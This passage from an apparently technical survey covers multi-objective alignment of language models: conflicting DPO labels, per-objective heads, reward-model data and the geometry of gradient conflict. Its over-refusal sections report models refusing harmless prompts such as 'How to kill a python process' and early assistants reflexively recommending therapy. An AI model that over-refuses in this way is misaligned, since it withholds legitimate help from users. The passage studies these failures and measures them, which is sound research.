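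Under DPO, conflicting labels on the same pair of responses push the policy in opposite directions. Let $z = \beta \log \rho_a - \beta \log \rho_b$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A larger $z$ means that training has shifted the policy further towards response $a$ and away from response $b$. The label that favours $a$ contributes a loss of $-\log \sigma(z)$, and the label that favours $b$ contributes $-\log \sigma(-z)$. With equal weights, their sum is smallest at $z = 0$, where the policy's preference between the two responses is the same as the reference model's. With weights of 0.8 on the first label and 0.2 on the second, the sum is smallest at $z \approx 1.39$, so the policy shifts towards $a$ by a limited amount.

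Li and colleagues tested the effect by training on equally large datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. The front got worse as the share of conflicts rose. At 90%, training one model per criterion and averaging their parameters did little better than the untrained model. When they replaced Alpaca-7B with LLaMA-2-7B, a stronger model of the same size, scores were higher on both criteria but declined in the same way. This is not surprising, because both models learned from the same fixed pairs, and this kind of training does not include writing a better third response, even though a model may be able to.

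Li and colleagues therefore had the model write a new response. The model drafts several responses to the prompt, reviews each against the different criteria and revises it. A filter keeps a revision only if it beats both original responses according to the model's own learned rewards. The model then trains on pairs that rank the new response above each original, so the labels no longer conflict.

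On BeaverTails, the method raised the helpfulness reward by 2.1 points and the harmlessness reward by 3.0 on average, in models of at most 7 billion parameters. It did not help when Li and colleagues replaced the conflicting pairs with non-conflicting ones, which suggests that the gain came from resolving conflicts.

However, the new responses did not meet the goal of beating both originals. The separate reward models that Li and colleagues used for evaluation rated the new responses well above the originals on harmlessness, but about 0.4 points below the more helpful original on helpfulness. They resemble the safe partial answer in the table, which is a good compromise.

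Dropping the conflicting pairs would be simpler, but it would also discard information. Li and colleagues found that datasets with fewer conflicts gave a narrower range of trade-offs. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that excluding all conflicting pairs can make alignment worse. Its method treats each combination of a pair and a criterion as a separate question for the annotator, and uses the annotation budget on the labels that are expected to change the policy most, whether or not they conflict.

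Using 1,800 labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, a 9-billion-parameter model reached an average reward of 10.72 with this method and 9.37 with randomly chosen labels. On HelpSteer, with five criteria, the difference was negligible (69.55 against 69.46). These figures measure the whole selection method, so they don't show how much the conflicting pairs contributed.

Developers can also change the prompts. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) argues that most balancing methods only choose a point on a fixed trade-off front. It proposes finding prompts whose answers earn reward on just one criterion, then rewriting those prompts so that an answer can earn reward on several. This raised the overall reward by 4.6% on average when the model trained on all criteria at once.

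### A token head for each objective

Separate heads made opposite labels harmless in the regression example, so one might give a language model separate heads too. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this with MAHALO, a system they present in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*. All objectives share the body of the model, but each has its own head, a final layer that turns the model's internal state into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Each head therefore defines a complete policy. The heads start as nearly identical copies of the model's original final layer.

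Each head trains with its own DPO loss, the helpfulness head on pairs labelled for helpfulness and the honesty head on pairs labelled for honesty. If the two labels for a pair conflict, one head can learn to prefer the first response and the other head the second. As in Caruana's network, the gradients combine only in the shared trunk, so the objectives compete over which features the trunk learns instead of over the output.

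However, the user reads only one answer. A MAHALO user can choose a single head, but then the other criteria don't directly affect the wording. To combine several objectives, MAHALO takes a weighted average of the heads' logits for each token and samples from the result, which brings back the conflict that training avoided.

Averaging the heads' logits can favor a response that each head rarely gives, as the three responses to the car-theft question show. Suppose each head has reached the optimum for its own criterion, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference. The helpfulness head gives the full answer 95% of the time and the partial answer 5%. The harmlessness head refuses 88% of the time and gives the partial answer 12%. Averaging logits means raising each probability to the power of its head's weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling the products to sum to 1. Applied to whole responses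 with equal weights, this gives the partial answer a probability of 86%, although neither head gave it more than 12%. The full answer and the refusal each have almost no chance under one of the heads, so their products are small.

This 86% matches the figure in the table because the two methods are equivalent. Liu and colleagues show that if the weights sum to 1, combining the single-reward optima in this way gives exactly the optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards. So even perfectly trained heads would lead to the same compromise as training one head on the weighted sum. If the reference model almost never gives the partial answer, averaging the heads brings its probability to about 1%, as before. But with separate heads, the developer can change the weights without retraining.

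The result is exact only for whole responses, but MAHALO averages one token at a time. Suppose the full and partial answers both begin with "Thieves" and the refusal begins with "Sorry". Averaging the heads first at the opening word and then at the choice between the two answers gives the partial answer 91%, the full answer 7% and the refusal 2%. The exact optimum is 86% for the partial answer and 7% for each of the others.

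Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, had earlier combined entire models, one for each objective, token by token. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, this gave an overall reward 12.8% higher than averaging the models' parameters. For harmlessness and humour, though, the method did not match models trained directly on the weighted sum.

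Shen and colleagues tested MAHALO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They then repeated the experiment with 7,500 pairs on which the helpfulness and honesty ratings disagreed. The table compares MAHALO with ordinary DPO on the pooled labels and with MODPO, a version of DPO that trains a single head on several objectives with fixed weights. The scores come from trained reward models.

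| Method | Helpful, all pairs | Honest, all pairs | Helpful, conflicting pairs | Honest, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| DPO, one head | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| MODPO, one head | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| MAHALO, helpfulness head | 0.631 | 0.347 | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| MAHALO, honesty head | 0.626 | 0.352 | 0.605 | 0.360 |
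| MAHALO, heads averaged | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.612 | 0.353 |

With all pairs, the average of the heads beat each head even on that head's own criterion. This is possible because the criteria mostly agree. Helpfulness and honesty had a correlation of 0.715 and disagreed on 24.2% of samples. When heads learn similar things, averaging them can cancel some of their individual errors. Efroni, Kretzu and colleagues argue in *Aligned Multi Objective Optimization* that research has concentrated too much on conflicting objectives, when in practice related ones often improve together.

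With only conflicting pairs, this advantage disappeared. Each head did best on its own criterion, and the average scored between them.

MODPO has a single head, like ordinary DPO, but did not collapse, so ordinary DPO's collapse is not strong evidence for separate heads. MODPO matched the averaged heads on helpfulness and scored 0.014 lower on honesty. Contradictory labels alone should have left the DPO model near its starting point, but it ended far below it, so something else probably went wrong in that run.

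Two example prompts show the difference between agreement and conflict. One is a request for a way to scan files for credit card numbers. The helpfulness head wrote a usable script, but it contained an error and printed the card numbers on the screen. The honesty head recorded only the file locations, and averaging the heads combined this caution with the helpfulness head's clear presentation. The other prompt is a question about what Real Madrid's president thinks of Ronaldo's contract. The helpfulness head speculated about Ronaldo's future, while the honesty head kept to the source passage. The speculation itself made the answer seem more helpful, so no wording could fully satisfy both criteria.

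On mathematics problems, the objectives were a correct answer and an engaging explanation. MAHALO's averaged heads solved 72.5% of the problems, the same as ordinary DPO, but 87.3% of their solutions were engaging, compared with 71.6% for DPO. The accuracy head alone produced engaging solutions 86.7% of the time, although its loss never rewarded them. So the trunk must have learned much of the engaging style, and the separate heads separated the objectives less than the design might suggest.

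Shen and colleagues also tried searching for better answers while the model writes. At each step, the model generates five continuations, and a separate scorer picks the one most likely to lead to a correct solution. With the starting model, this raised accuracy from 68.5% to 79.9% but lowered engagement from 51.3% to 45.5%. With MAHALO's averaged heads, the search gave 80.0% accuracy and 85.5% engagement. The trained model could therefore produce solutions that were both correct and engaging, but it did so less often without the search.

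A model with a single head can also leave the choice of weights until it is in use. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, do this by putting the weights into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by the user's question. Each trade-off then has its own prompt, much as each task did in T5. But for any given weights, the model still writes one response, which both criteria score.

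## Where alignment training is still ordinary multi-task learning

At some stages of alignment training, the objectives do not score the same response. Some reward models have a separate head for each criterion, and many datasets and training runs use separate prompts for each objective. In these cases the objectives mostly compete for shared parameters, as in classical multi-task learning.

### Reward models with several heads

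Developers can give a reward model one head for each attribute, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and train each head on ratings of that attribute. The loss is then the same weighted sum as in Caruana's networks, with the prompt and response together as the input.

This is classical multi-task learning even though all the ratings describe one response, because the response is now an input. In the Tylenol example, answer A scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for honesty. Each head can predict its own score correctly, so a wide enough trunk can support both. The conflict begins when the developer combines the scores into a reward and the policy has to produce one answer.

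Developers can also avoid sharing altogether. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, trained two independent models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

### Separate prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic's early assistants learned from a reward model with a single head, but the reward model's two kinds of training data came from different conversations. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to chat with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they did adversarial testing, called red teaming, in which they tried to provoke harmful output, for example by asking for help with a bank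 robbery, and picked the more harmful response.

The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 red-teaming ones. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

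Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the shares of helpfulness and red-teaming data from 0% to 100%. A model trained on only one kind did significantly worse than chance on the other. If the criteria were unrelated, its accuracy would have been about 50%. It probably did worse because the response that complies more fully tends to be better in a helpfulness conversation and worse in a red-teaming one.

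Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data learned both. Larger models were more accurate on both kinds of data and less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. In a related test, Bai and colleagues raised the weight of the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

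A conflict that shrinks as the model grows looks like capacity conflict rather than output conflict.

### The prompt as a task label

Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model may first classify the data and then score the response accordingly. In simplified form, its score would be

$$r(x,y) = p(x)\, r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + (1 - p(x))\, r_{\text{harm}}(x,y)$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's confidence that prompt $x$ is an ordinary request and not a red-teaming attempt. This does the work of T5's prefix, except that the model has to infer the task from the request itself.

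Large models can make this inference fairly well. Bai and colleagues recorded a language model's internal activations on helpfulness prompts and measured how far new prompts lay from them. Without any red-teaming examples, the best model placed a random red-teaming prompt further away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, the figure was 94% for the largest model and 86% for the smallest.

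The method fails when a prompt resembles both harmful and harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model to reject more harmful prompts can also make it reject harmless prompts that look like them. The paper gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but contains the words "how to kill a python".

For example, suppose an answer scores 2 and a refusal −2 under $r_{\text{help}}$, and the reverse under $r_{\text{harm}}$. By the formula, the answer then leads the refusal by $4(2p - 1)$. If $p$ is 0.95, the lead is 3.6, and the answer has a 97% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry model. If the word "kill" lowers $p$ to 0.3, the lead becomes −1.6 and the refusal has an 83% chance of being preferred, so training on this reward would teach the policy to refuse.

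This is over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (2024) defines as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. In the Python example, the objectives don't really conflict, because stopping a program harms nobody. The reward model has misclassified the prompt, and more capacity or better data could correct the error.

In a harder, borderline case from *OR-Bench*, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could send the same prompt, so its wording cannot settle which objective should apply. Both objectives then apply to one response, and a detailed list of methods may score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. This reintroduces output conflict, even though no annotator labelled the same pair twice.

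Bai and colleagues found over-refusal in their early policies, which recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They argue that this happened because a reply such as "I can't answer that" scores well on red-teaming prompts and is much easier to learn than being helpful.

The data also contained few good replies to harmful requests after the first turn, because workers picked the more harmful response and the conversation continued from there. A good reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They recommended that future workers choose the best response instead of the worst.

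### Over-refusal in recent measurements

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models, mostly from older generations. The table gives OR-Bench results for five of these models, as judged by a language model.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
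| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across 21 models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). This does not rule out a trade-off within each model, because some models are better than others at telling prompts apart. Airavata, for example, did badly on both measures. Qwen-2.5-7B made few errors of either kind, so even a small model could avoid most of the conflict on these prompts.

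*SSP-Bench* (2026) found the opposite pattern with different models and newly generated prompts. Models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless borderline prompts. The correlation evidently depends on which models and prompts a benchmark includes.

The subject of the prompts also matters. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. For the more capable Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Attackers and defenders often need the same information about a security flaw, so cybersecurity prompts probably give a model less evidence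 for telling them apart.

One remedy for over-refusal is training data that makes the boundary between harmless and harmful prompts clearer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs prompts about the same event or institution, where the harmless one asks for a factual explanation and the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. Since the topic is the same, the model has to tell the prompts apart by what the user is asking it to do. Adding these pairs sharply reduced refusals of harmless prompts near the boundary, while refusals of harmful prompts stayed high. This fits the view that much over-refusal comes from misreading the prompt.

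### Mathematics, chat and other mixed domains

Reinforcement learning on several domains usually gives each domain its own prompts and its own reward:

$$\max_\theta \; \sum_k w_k \, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_k(x,y)\big]$$

Each domain $k$ has its own data $D_k$ and reward $R_k$, so only one reward scores any given response. As in T5, the domains share all parameters but not the data.

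Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, studied this arrangement in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used 8,523 math prompts, where a correct answer earned a reward of 1, and 7,544 chat prompts, where a reward model scored the response. In some runs they added 7,930 instruction-following prompts, where the reward was the share of stated constraints the response met.

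A Qwen model trained only on mathematics averaged 61.3 on mathematics tests and 3.3 on chat tests. One trained only on chat averaged 54.8 on mathematics and 47.9 on chat. Mixing both kinds of prompts in every batch gave 58.9 on mathematics and 38.0 on chat, below the mathematics-only model on mathematics and below the chat-only model on chat.

Mathematics problems are easy to tell from chat messages, so the two rewards rarely favor different responses to the same prompt. But both rewards affect the model's general habits. Cai and colleagues found that policy entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. When mathematics came first, the model started chat training with less varied outputs and reached only 38.3 on chat. In mixed training, the gradients from the two domains often conflicted, and the amount of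 conflict varied across modules, such as the attention and feed-forward blocks in each layer.

Cai and colleagues therefore treat each module separately. Their method, Modular Gradient Surgery, applies PCGrad within each module, removing the part of one domain's gradient that opposes another's. Earlier practice was to apply PCGrad to the gradient of the whole network. The two versions differ because the inner product for the whole network is a sum over modules:

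$$\langle g_1, g_2\rangle = \sum_{\phi} \langle g_1[\phi],\, g_2[\phi]\rangle$$

Here $g_k[\phi]$ is the part of domain $k$'s gradient that belongs to module $\phi$. Suppose two domains' gradients have an inner product of +3 in one module and −2 in another. The total is +1, so the global version doesn't correct the conflict in the second module. If the inner products are +2 and −3, the total is −1, and the global version changes the gradient in both modules, although the domains agree in the first.

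The table shows the results of training on mathematics and chat. The overall averages also include tests of instruction following and general knowledge.

| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, chat | Qwen, overall | Llama, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| Global surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 | 30.1 |
| Modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 30.2 |

Modular surgery scored 4.5 points higher than plain mixing on Qwen and 4.3 points higher on Llama, but only 0.7 and 0.1 points higher than global surgery. Most of the improvement in Qwen's chat score came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3.

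Adding instruction following as a third training domain made the choice between global and modular surgery matter more. On Llama, plain mixing averaged 27.3, global surgery 30.3 and modular surgery 32.6. On Qwen, plain mixing averaged 44.6, global surgery was lower at 43.0, and modular surgery was only slightly higher at 45.0.

Research outside reinforcement learning also supports the finding that conflict is local. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on eight languages, each with its own loss, in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026). Conflicts between the languages' gradients often concentrated in particular layers, such as the earliest or the last. Resolving them within blocks of parameters raised average scores on the training languages by 0.8 to 1.8 points over fine-tuning with balanced batches.

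But training on several domains together sometimes causes little interference. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, all with automatically checkable rewards. The mixed model beat the specialist for the relevant domain on six of nine benchmarks, although it had about half as much training in each domain. It scored 81.2 on a mathematics competition, against 77.7 for the mathematics specialist, but was slightly worse than the coding specialist at coding.

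That study measured interference only by test scores, so the tasks' gradients may still have conflicted. It also did not include open-ended chat with a learned reward. Careful reasoning helps in mathematics, coding and science, so these domains may have more in common with one another than mathematics has with chat.

Some systems have separate prompts but are harder to classify. In *ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026), one model first selects the relevant columns of a database and then writes a query that uses them. Each role has its own prompt, responses and reward, and *ACE-SQL* applies PCGrad to the two gradients. The two rewards never score the same response, but the selected columns become part of the query prompt, so training the model to select columns changes the data it uses to learn to write queries.

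### Datasets that label the same responses

PKU-SafeRLHF labels the same pairs of responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Language models wrote most of its 44,600 prompts, using safety guidelines and examples for each of 19 categories of harm. For each prompt, Ji and colleagues generated one response with a model's default settings and ten more with greater randomness, then kept responses that were well written and different from one another.

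A team of 28 annotators labelled the responses with help from an AI system, which *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies as GPT-4. They first marked whether each response was safe and, if not, what kind of harm it involved and how severe it was. They then compared the responses in pairs, deciding separately which was more helpful and which was more harmless. The safety marks are still useful because the more harmless of two responses may be unsafe.

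The dataset also has a version with a single label, for which annotators weighed helpfulness and harmlessness together. Any conflict between the two is settled before training, and the label doesn't record it. Ji and colleagues got better results with separate labels. The 7-billion-parameter Alpaca2 model beat its untrained version on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons after training on separate labels, and in 88.6% after training on single labels. But the training method also changed, from ordinary RLHF to a version that treats harmlessness as a constraint, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

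The labels in *UltraFeedback* (2023) come from GPT-4, which reads four responses to the same prompt and rates them on one aspect at a time. For instruction following, a 1 means the response is irrelevant and a 5 means it fully meets the goal and the restrictions.

Developers can turn such ratings into preference pairs. If one response gets 5 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty, and another gets 3 and 4, the two criteria produce opposite labels. The same ratings could also train a reward model with two heads, which would predict both without conflict. UltraFeedback's criteria mostly agree, perhaps partly because one judge rates every aspect, and a generally good impression of a response may raise all of its ratings.

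### A test for a given dataset

A developer can find out which kind of conflict to expect by checking whether the objectives share prompts, responses and labels.

| Training data | Same prompts? | Same responses? | Labels | Where the objectives can conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and chat (Cai and colleagues) | No | No | One reward per response | Shared parameters |
| Helpfulness and red teaming (Bai and colleagues) | Rarely | No | One per pair | Shared parameters, and the response to borderline prompts |
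| PKU-SafeRLHF, single labels | Yes | Yes | One combined label per pair | The annotator's judgement, before training |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels | Yes | Yes | Two per pair | The response, where the labels disagree |
| *UltraFeedback* | Yes | Yes | One rating per criterion | The response, where the ratings disagree |

If the objectives use different prompts, developers can train a simple classifier to guess which objective a prompt belongs to. The policy is likely to over-refuse on prompts the classifier cannot place. If the objectives share responses, developers can count how often their labels disagree. In the intermediate case, the objectives share prompts but not responses. No prompt-response pair then has contradictory labels, but the policy still has to divide its probability among all the responses to each prompt.

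Whether the objectives score the same response can change between stages of training. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still uses Bai and colleagues' data, now known as HH-RLHF, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. In *GD²PO* (2026), the helpfulness and safety reward models are trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the prompts for reinforcement learning come from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and both models score every response that the policy samples. Similarly, if a developer trained two reward models on Bai and colleagues' separate conversations and applied both to every response, the two objectives would score the same responses even though they did not in the original data.

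## How the gradients of several objectives relate on one response

Two objectives interfere at a training step if a parameter change that improves one makes the other worse. The standard check is the inner product of their gradients, $\langle g_1, g_2\rangle$. A small step of size $\eta$ down the gradient of the first loss changes the second loss by about $-\eta\langle g_1, g_2\rangle$, so the second loss rises if the inner product is negative. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced PCGrad, defines this gradient conflict by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which has the same sign as the inner product.

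The cosine between two objectives' gradients can be anything from −1 to 1 in a network with separate heads, but only −1 or 1 on one response that every objective scores as a whole. Both follow from short derivations.

### How a task's error reaches the trunk

Let $h$ be the trunk's output for one input, and let head $i$ be a matrix $H_i$, so that the prediction for task $i$ is $H_i h$. Let $e_i$ be the gradient of the loss $L_i$ with respect to that prediction. For half the squared error, $e_i$ is just the prediction minus the label. The chain rule then gives

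$$\nabla_{H_i} L_i = e_i h^\top, \qquad \nabla_h L_i = H_i^\top e_i$$

The first formula contains no other task's error, so each head receives a gradient only from its own task. Sener and Koltun's condition for a point where no small step improves every task reflects this. It requires each head's gradient to be zero, but in the trunk it requires only that some weighted average of the tasks' gradients be zero.

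The second formula describes what the trunk receives. Each error passes back through its own head, and the inner product of two tasks' gradients at the trunk's output is

$$\langle \nabla_h L_1, \nabla_h L_2 \rangle = e_1^\top H_1 H_2^\top e_2$$

Whether two tasks' gradients agree on the shared trunk depends on the heads as well as the errors, and training can change the heads. Suppose the trunk has a single feature with value 0.3, and the labels are 0.8 for the first task and −0.8 for the second. With head weights of 1 and −1, the predictions are 0.3 and −0.3, and the errors are −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each error by its head's weight gives −0.5 for both tasks, so gradient descent on either task raises the feature. If both tasks shared the first head, the errors would be −0.5 and 1.1, and the gradients would oppose each other.

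When the two heads read entirely separate features, $H_1 H_2^\top$ is zero and the tasks do not interact at the trunk's output at all, whatever their errors. (The trunk's own layers then carry both signals back to the shared parameters, which can change the angle between them.)

Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), in *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective*, argue that ordinary multi-task learning is a poor test of methods for handling trade-offs because each loss has its own output and some parameters of its own, whereas in a problem such as making one prediction both accurate and fair, the objectives share all the parameters. They trained small networks to recognise two overlapping digits in one image. Joint training did slightly worse than training a separate network for each digit, but the gap in a combined score for both tasks shrank from 0.010 to 0.001 as the network grew from 20,000 to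 14 million parameters. When the image combined a digit with an item of clothing, the gap shrank only from 0.043 to 0.023, so increasing the network's size did not remove all of the interference.

### One sampled response

The criteria for a language model's response have no heads of their own. By the policy gradient, the contribution of objective $i$ on a sampled response $y$ is

$$g_i = A_i(x,y)\, u(y), \qquad u(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

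The vector $u(y)$ has one entry for every parameter of the model, and it is the direction that makes this response more likely. It does not depend on the objective. The advantage $A_i$ does, but it is a single number. So

$$\langle g_1, g_2 \rangle = A_1 A_2\, \|u(y)\|^2$$

On a single response, the objectives' gradients all lie on one line and differ only in sign and size. The cosine between any two of them is 1 if their advantages have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs.

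Answer A to the Tylenol question, the list of false reasons, scored 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.3 for harmlessness and 0 for honesty. If the baseline for each criterion is the average score of the three answers, answer A's advantages are +0.37, −0.37 and −0.60. With weights of one third each, the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients cancel, and the sum is $-0.20\,u(y)$. This is the same update as in the first section, where the scores were combined before subtracting the baseline.

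A larger model gives $u(y)$ more components, but each objective still multiplies the whole vector by one number. The two gradients therefore lie along the same line however many parameters the model has. In a multi-task network, training the heads can change the angle between the gradients.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) uses the same factorisation to save computation. With the shared direction factored out of the sum, a method can choose the objectives' weights from their advantages alone, without comparing gradients that have billions of entries.

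For multi-task learning, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad can stop at a poor solution if the cosine between two gradients is exactly −1, but they consider this unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy. When two objectives give a single response advantages of opposite sign, however, the cosine is always −1, and noise in the scores changes only the lengths of the gradients unless it flips the sign of an advantage.

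### Conditions for the gradients to share a line

The derivation assumes that each objective gives the whole response one score, so every token has the same advantage. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, copies each reward's advantage to all tokens of the response. If the objectives scored individual tokens, each objective's gradient would be $\sum_t A_{i,t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and the gradients of two objectives that emphasised different tokens could point in different directions.

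The objectives also must not have separate KL terms. Suppose each objective's gradient included its own penalty, giving $g_i = A_i u(y) - \beta k$, where $k$ is the gradient of the KL divergence. In general $k$ is not parallel to $u(y)$, so the cosine between two gradients could fall between −1 and 1, even though the objectives' disagreement about the response would be unchanged. Fang and colleagues avoid this by adding one shared KL term after combining the rewards' gradients.

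Clipping is a less obvious exception. Many training methods take several steps on the same sampled responses and ignore a token once its probability has moved too far from its value at sampling. This limit applies to a rise if the token's advantage is positive and to a fall if it is negative.

Suppose a response has two tokens, the clipping limit is 20%, and the first token's probability has risen by 30% while the second's has fallen by 30%. An objective with a positive advantage then gets a gradient only from the second token, and an objective with a negative advantage gets one only from the first. If a method clips each objective separately, as Fang and colleagues do, the two gradients no longer lie on the same line, and their inner product may be zero. The result is exact on the first step after sampling, because no probability has changed.

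### One preference pair with two labels

DPO leads to the same geometry when two criteria label the same pair of responses. Let $z = \beta\log\rho_a - \beta\log\rho_b$ again measure how far training has shifted the policy towards response $a$ and away from response $b$. The reference model is fixed, so

$$\nabla_\theta z = \beta\,\big(u(a) - u(b)\big)$$

The gradient of the loss is $-\sigma(-z)\nabla_\theta z$ for a label that favours $a$ and $\sigma(z)\nabla_\theta z$ for a label that favours $b$. Labels that agree therefore produce identical gradients, and labels that disagree produce gradients in exactly opposite directions.

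The sizes of the gradients depend on $z$. At the start of training, $z$ is zero and both factors are one half, so the gradients from two opposite labels cancel if their weights are equal.

The result holds for any loss that depends on the parameters only through $z$. It fails if one objective has an extra term, such as a reward for making the winning response more likely in absolute terms, or if the criteria label different pairs.

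Two objectives can have opposite labels on most of the pairs in a dataset. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, trained models on summaries of Reddit posts with two objectives, quality and conciseness. Human annotators had chosen the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one was automatically labeled the more concise. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, the annotators had chosen the longer summary, so the two labels were opposite.

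On roughly 55,700 pairs, then, the two DPO gradients point in opposite directions, and on the other 37,100 or so they point the same way. Let $a$ now stand for the sum of the quality gradients over the pairs where the labels agree, and $d$ for the sum where they disagree. At the start of training,

$$g_{\text{quality}} = a + d, \qquad g_{\text{concise}} = a - d, \qquad \langle g_{\text{quality}}, g_{\text{concise}} \rangle = \|a\|^2 - \|d\|^2$$

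If the gradients of all pairs had the same length and were at right angles to one another, the overall cosine would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, a mild conflict, even though the cosine for each pair is 1 or −1. Equal weights would leave only $a$ in the first update, so training would first learn from the 40% of pairs on which the labels agree. With weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on conciseness, the update would be $a + 0.6d$.

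The gradients from real pairs are not at right angles to each other. In every conflicting pair, the better summary is also the longer one, so the gradients probably share a component that favours length, and this component grows as they are added together. The 60% figure alone therefore does not determine the angle between the two objectives' gradients.

### A batch of responses

A training batch contains many responses, and each response $n$ has its own direction $u_n$. The gradient of objective $i$ is a weighted sum of these directions, $g_i = \sum_n A_i^{(n)} u_n$, so two objectives that weight the responses differently can have gradients at any angle to each other.

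For example, two responses to different prompts might have directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ that are perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose their advantages are 1 and 0.5 under the first objective, and −0.2 and 1 under the second.

| | First response | Second response | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, objective 1 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Advantage, objective 2 | −0.2 | 1 | |
| Contribution to the inner product | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

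The inner product of the batch gradients is +0.3 and their cosine is about 0.26, so a check on them would find no conflict. But the two objectives push the probability of the first response in opposite directions. With equal weights the update is $0.4u_1 + 0.75u_2$, which makes the first response more likely even though it scored below the baseline on the second objective. The second objective still improves overall, because it gains more from the second response than it loses from the first.

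The result also depends on the overlap between the directions $u_1$ and $u_2$. If their inner product is $c$ instead of zero, the inner product of the two gradients becomes $0.3 + 0.9c$. At $c = -0.5$ it is −0.15, which counts as a conflict, although the scores are the same. A network's architecture and size can affect this overlap, and therefore the angle between the gradients on a batch, but they cannot change the angle on a single response.

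When the responses share a prompt, the baseline further restricts the possible gradient directions. If there are two responses and the baseline is their average score, their advantages under any objective are equal and opposite. Every gradient is therefore a multiple of $u_1 - u_2$, so the gradients again lie on one line, as in DPO. With three responses, the gradients can span a plane. If the directions for the three answers to the Tylenol question were at right angles to each other, the cosine between gradients would be −0.68 for helpfulness and harmlessness, −0.79 for helpfulness and honesty, and 0.99 for harmlessness and honesty.

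An objective can also have no gradient on a group of responses, because its advantages are all zero if every response gets the same score. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, calculate how often this happens for a reward that is either 0 or 1. If a response earns the reward with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent responses contains both outcomes with probability

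$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

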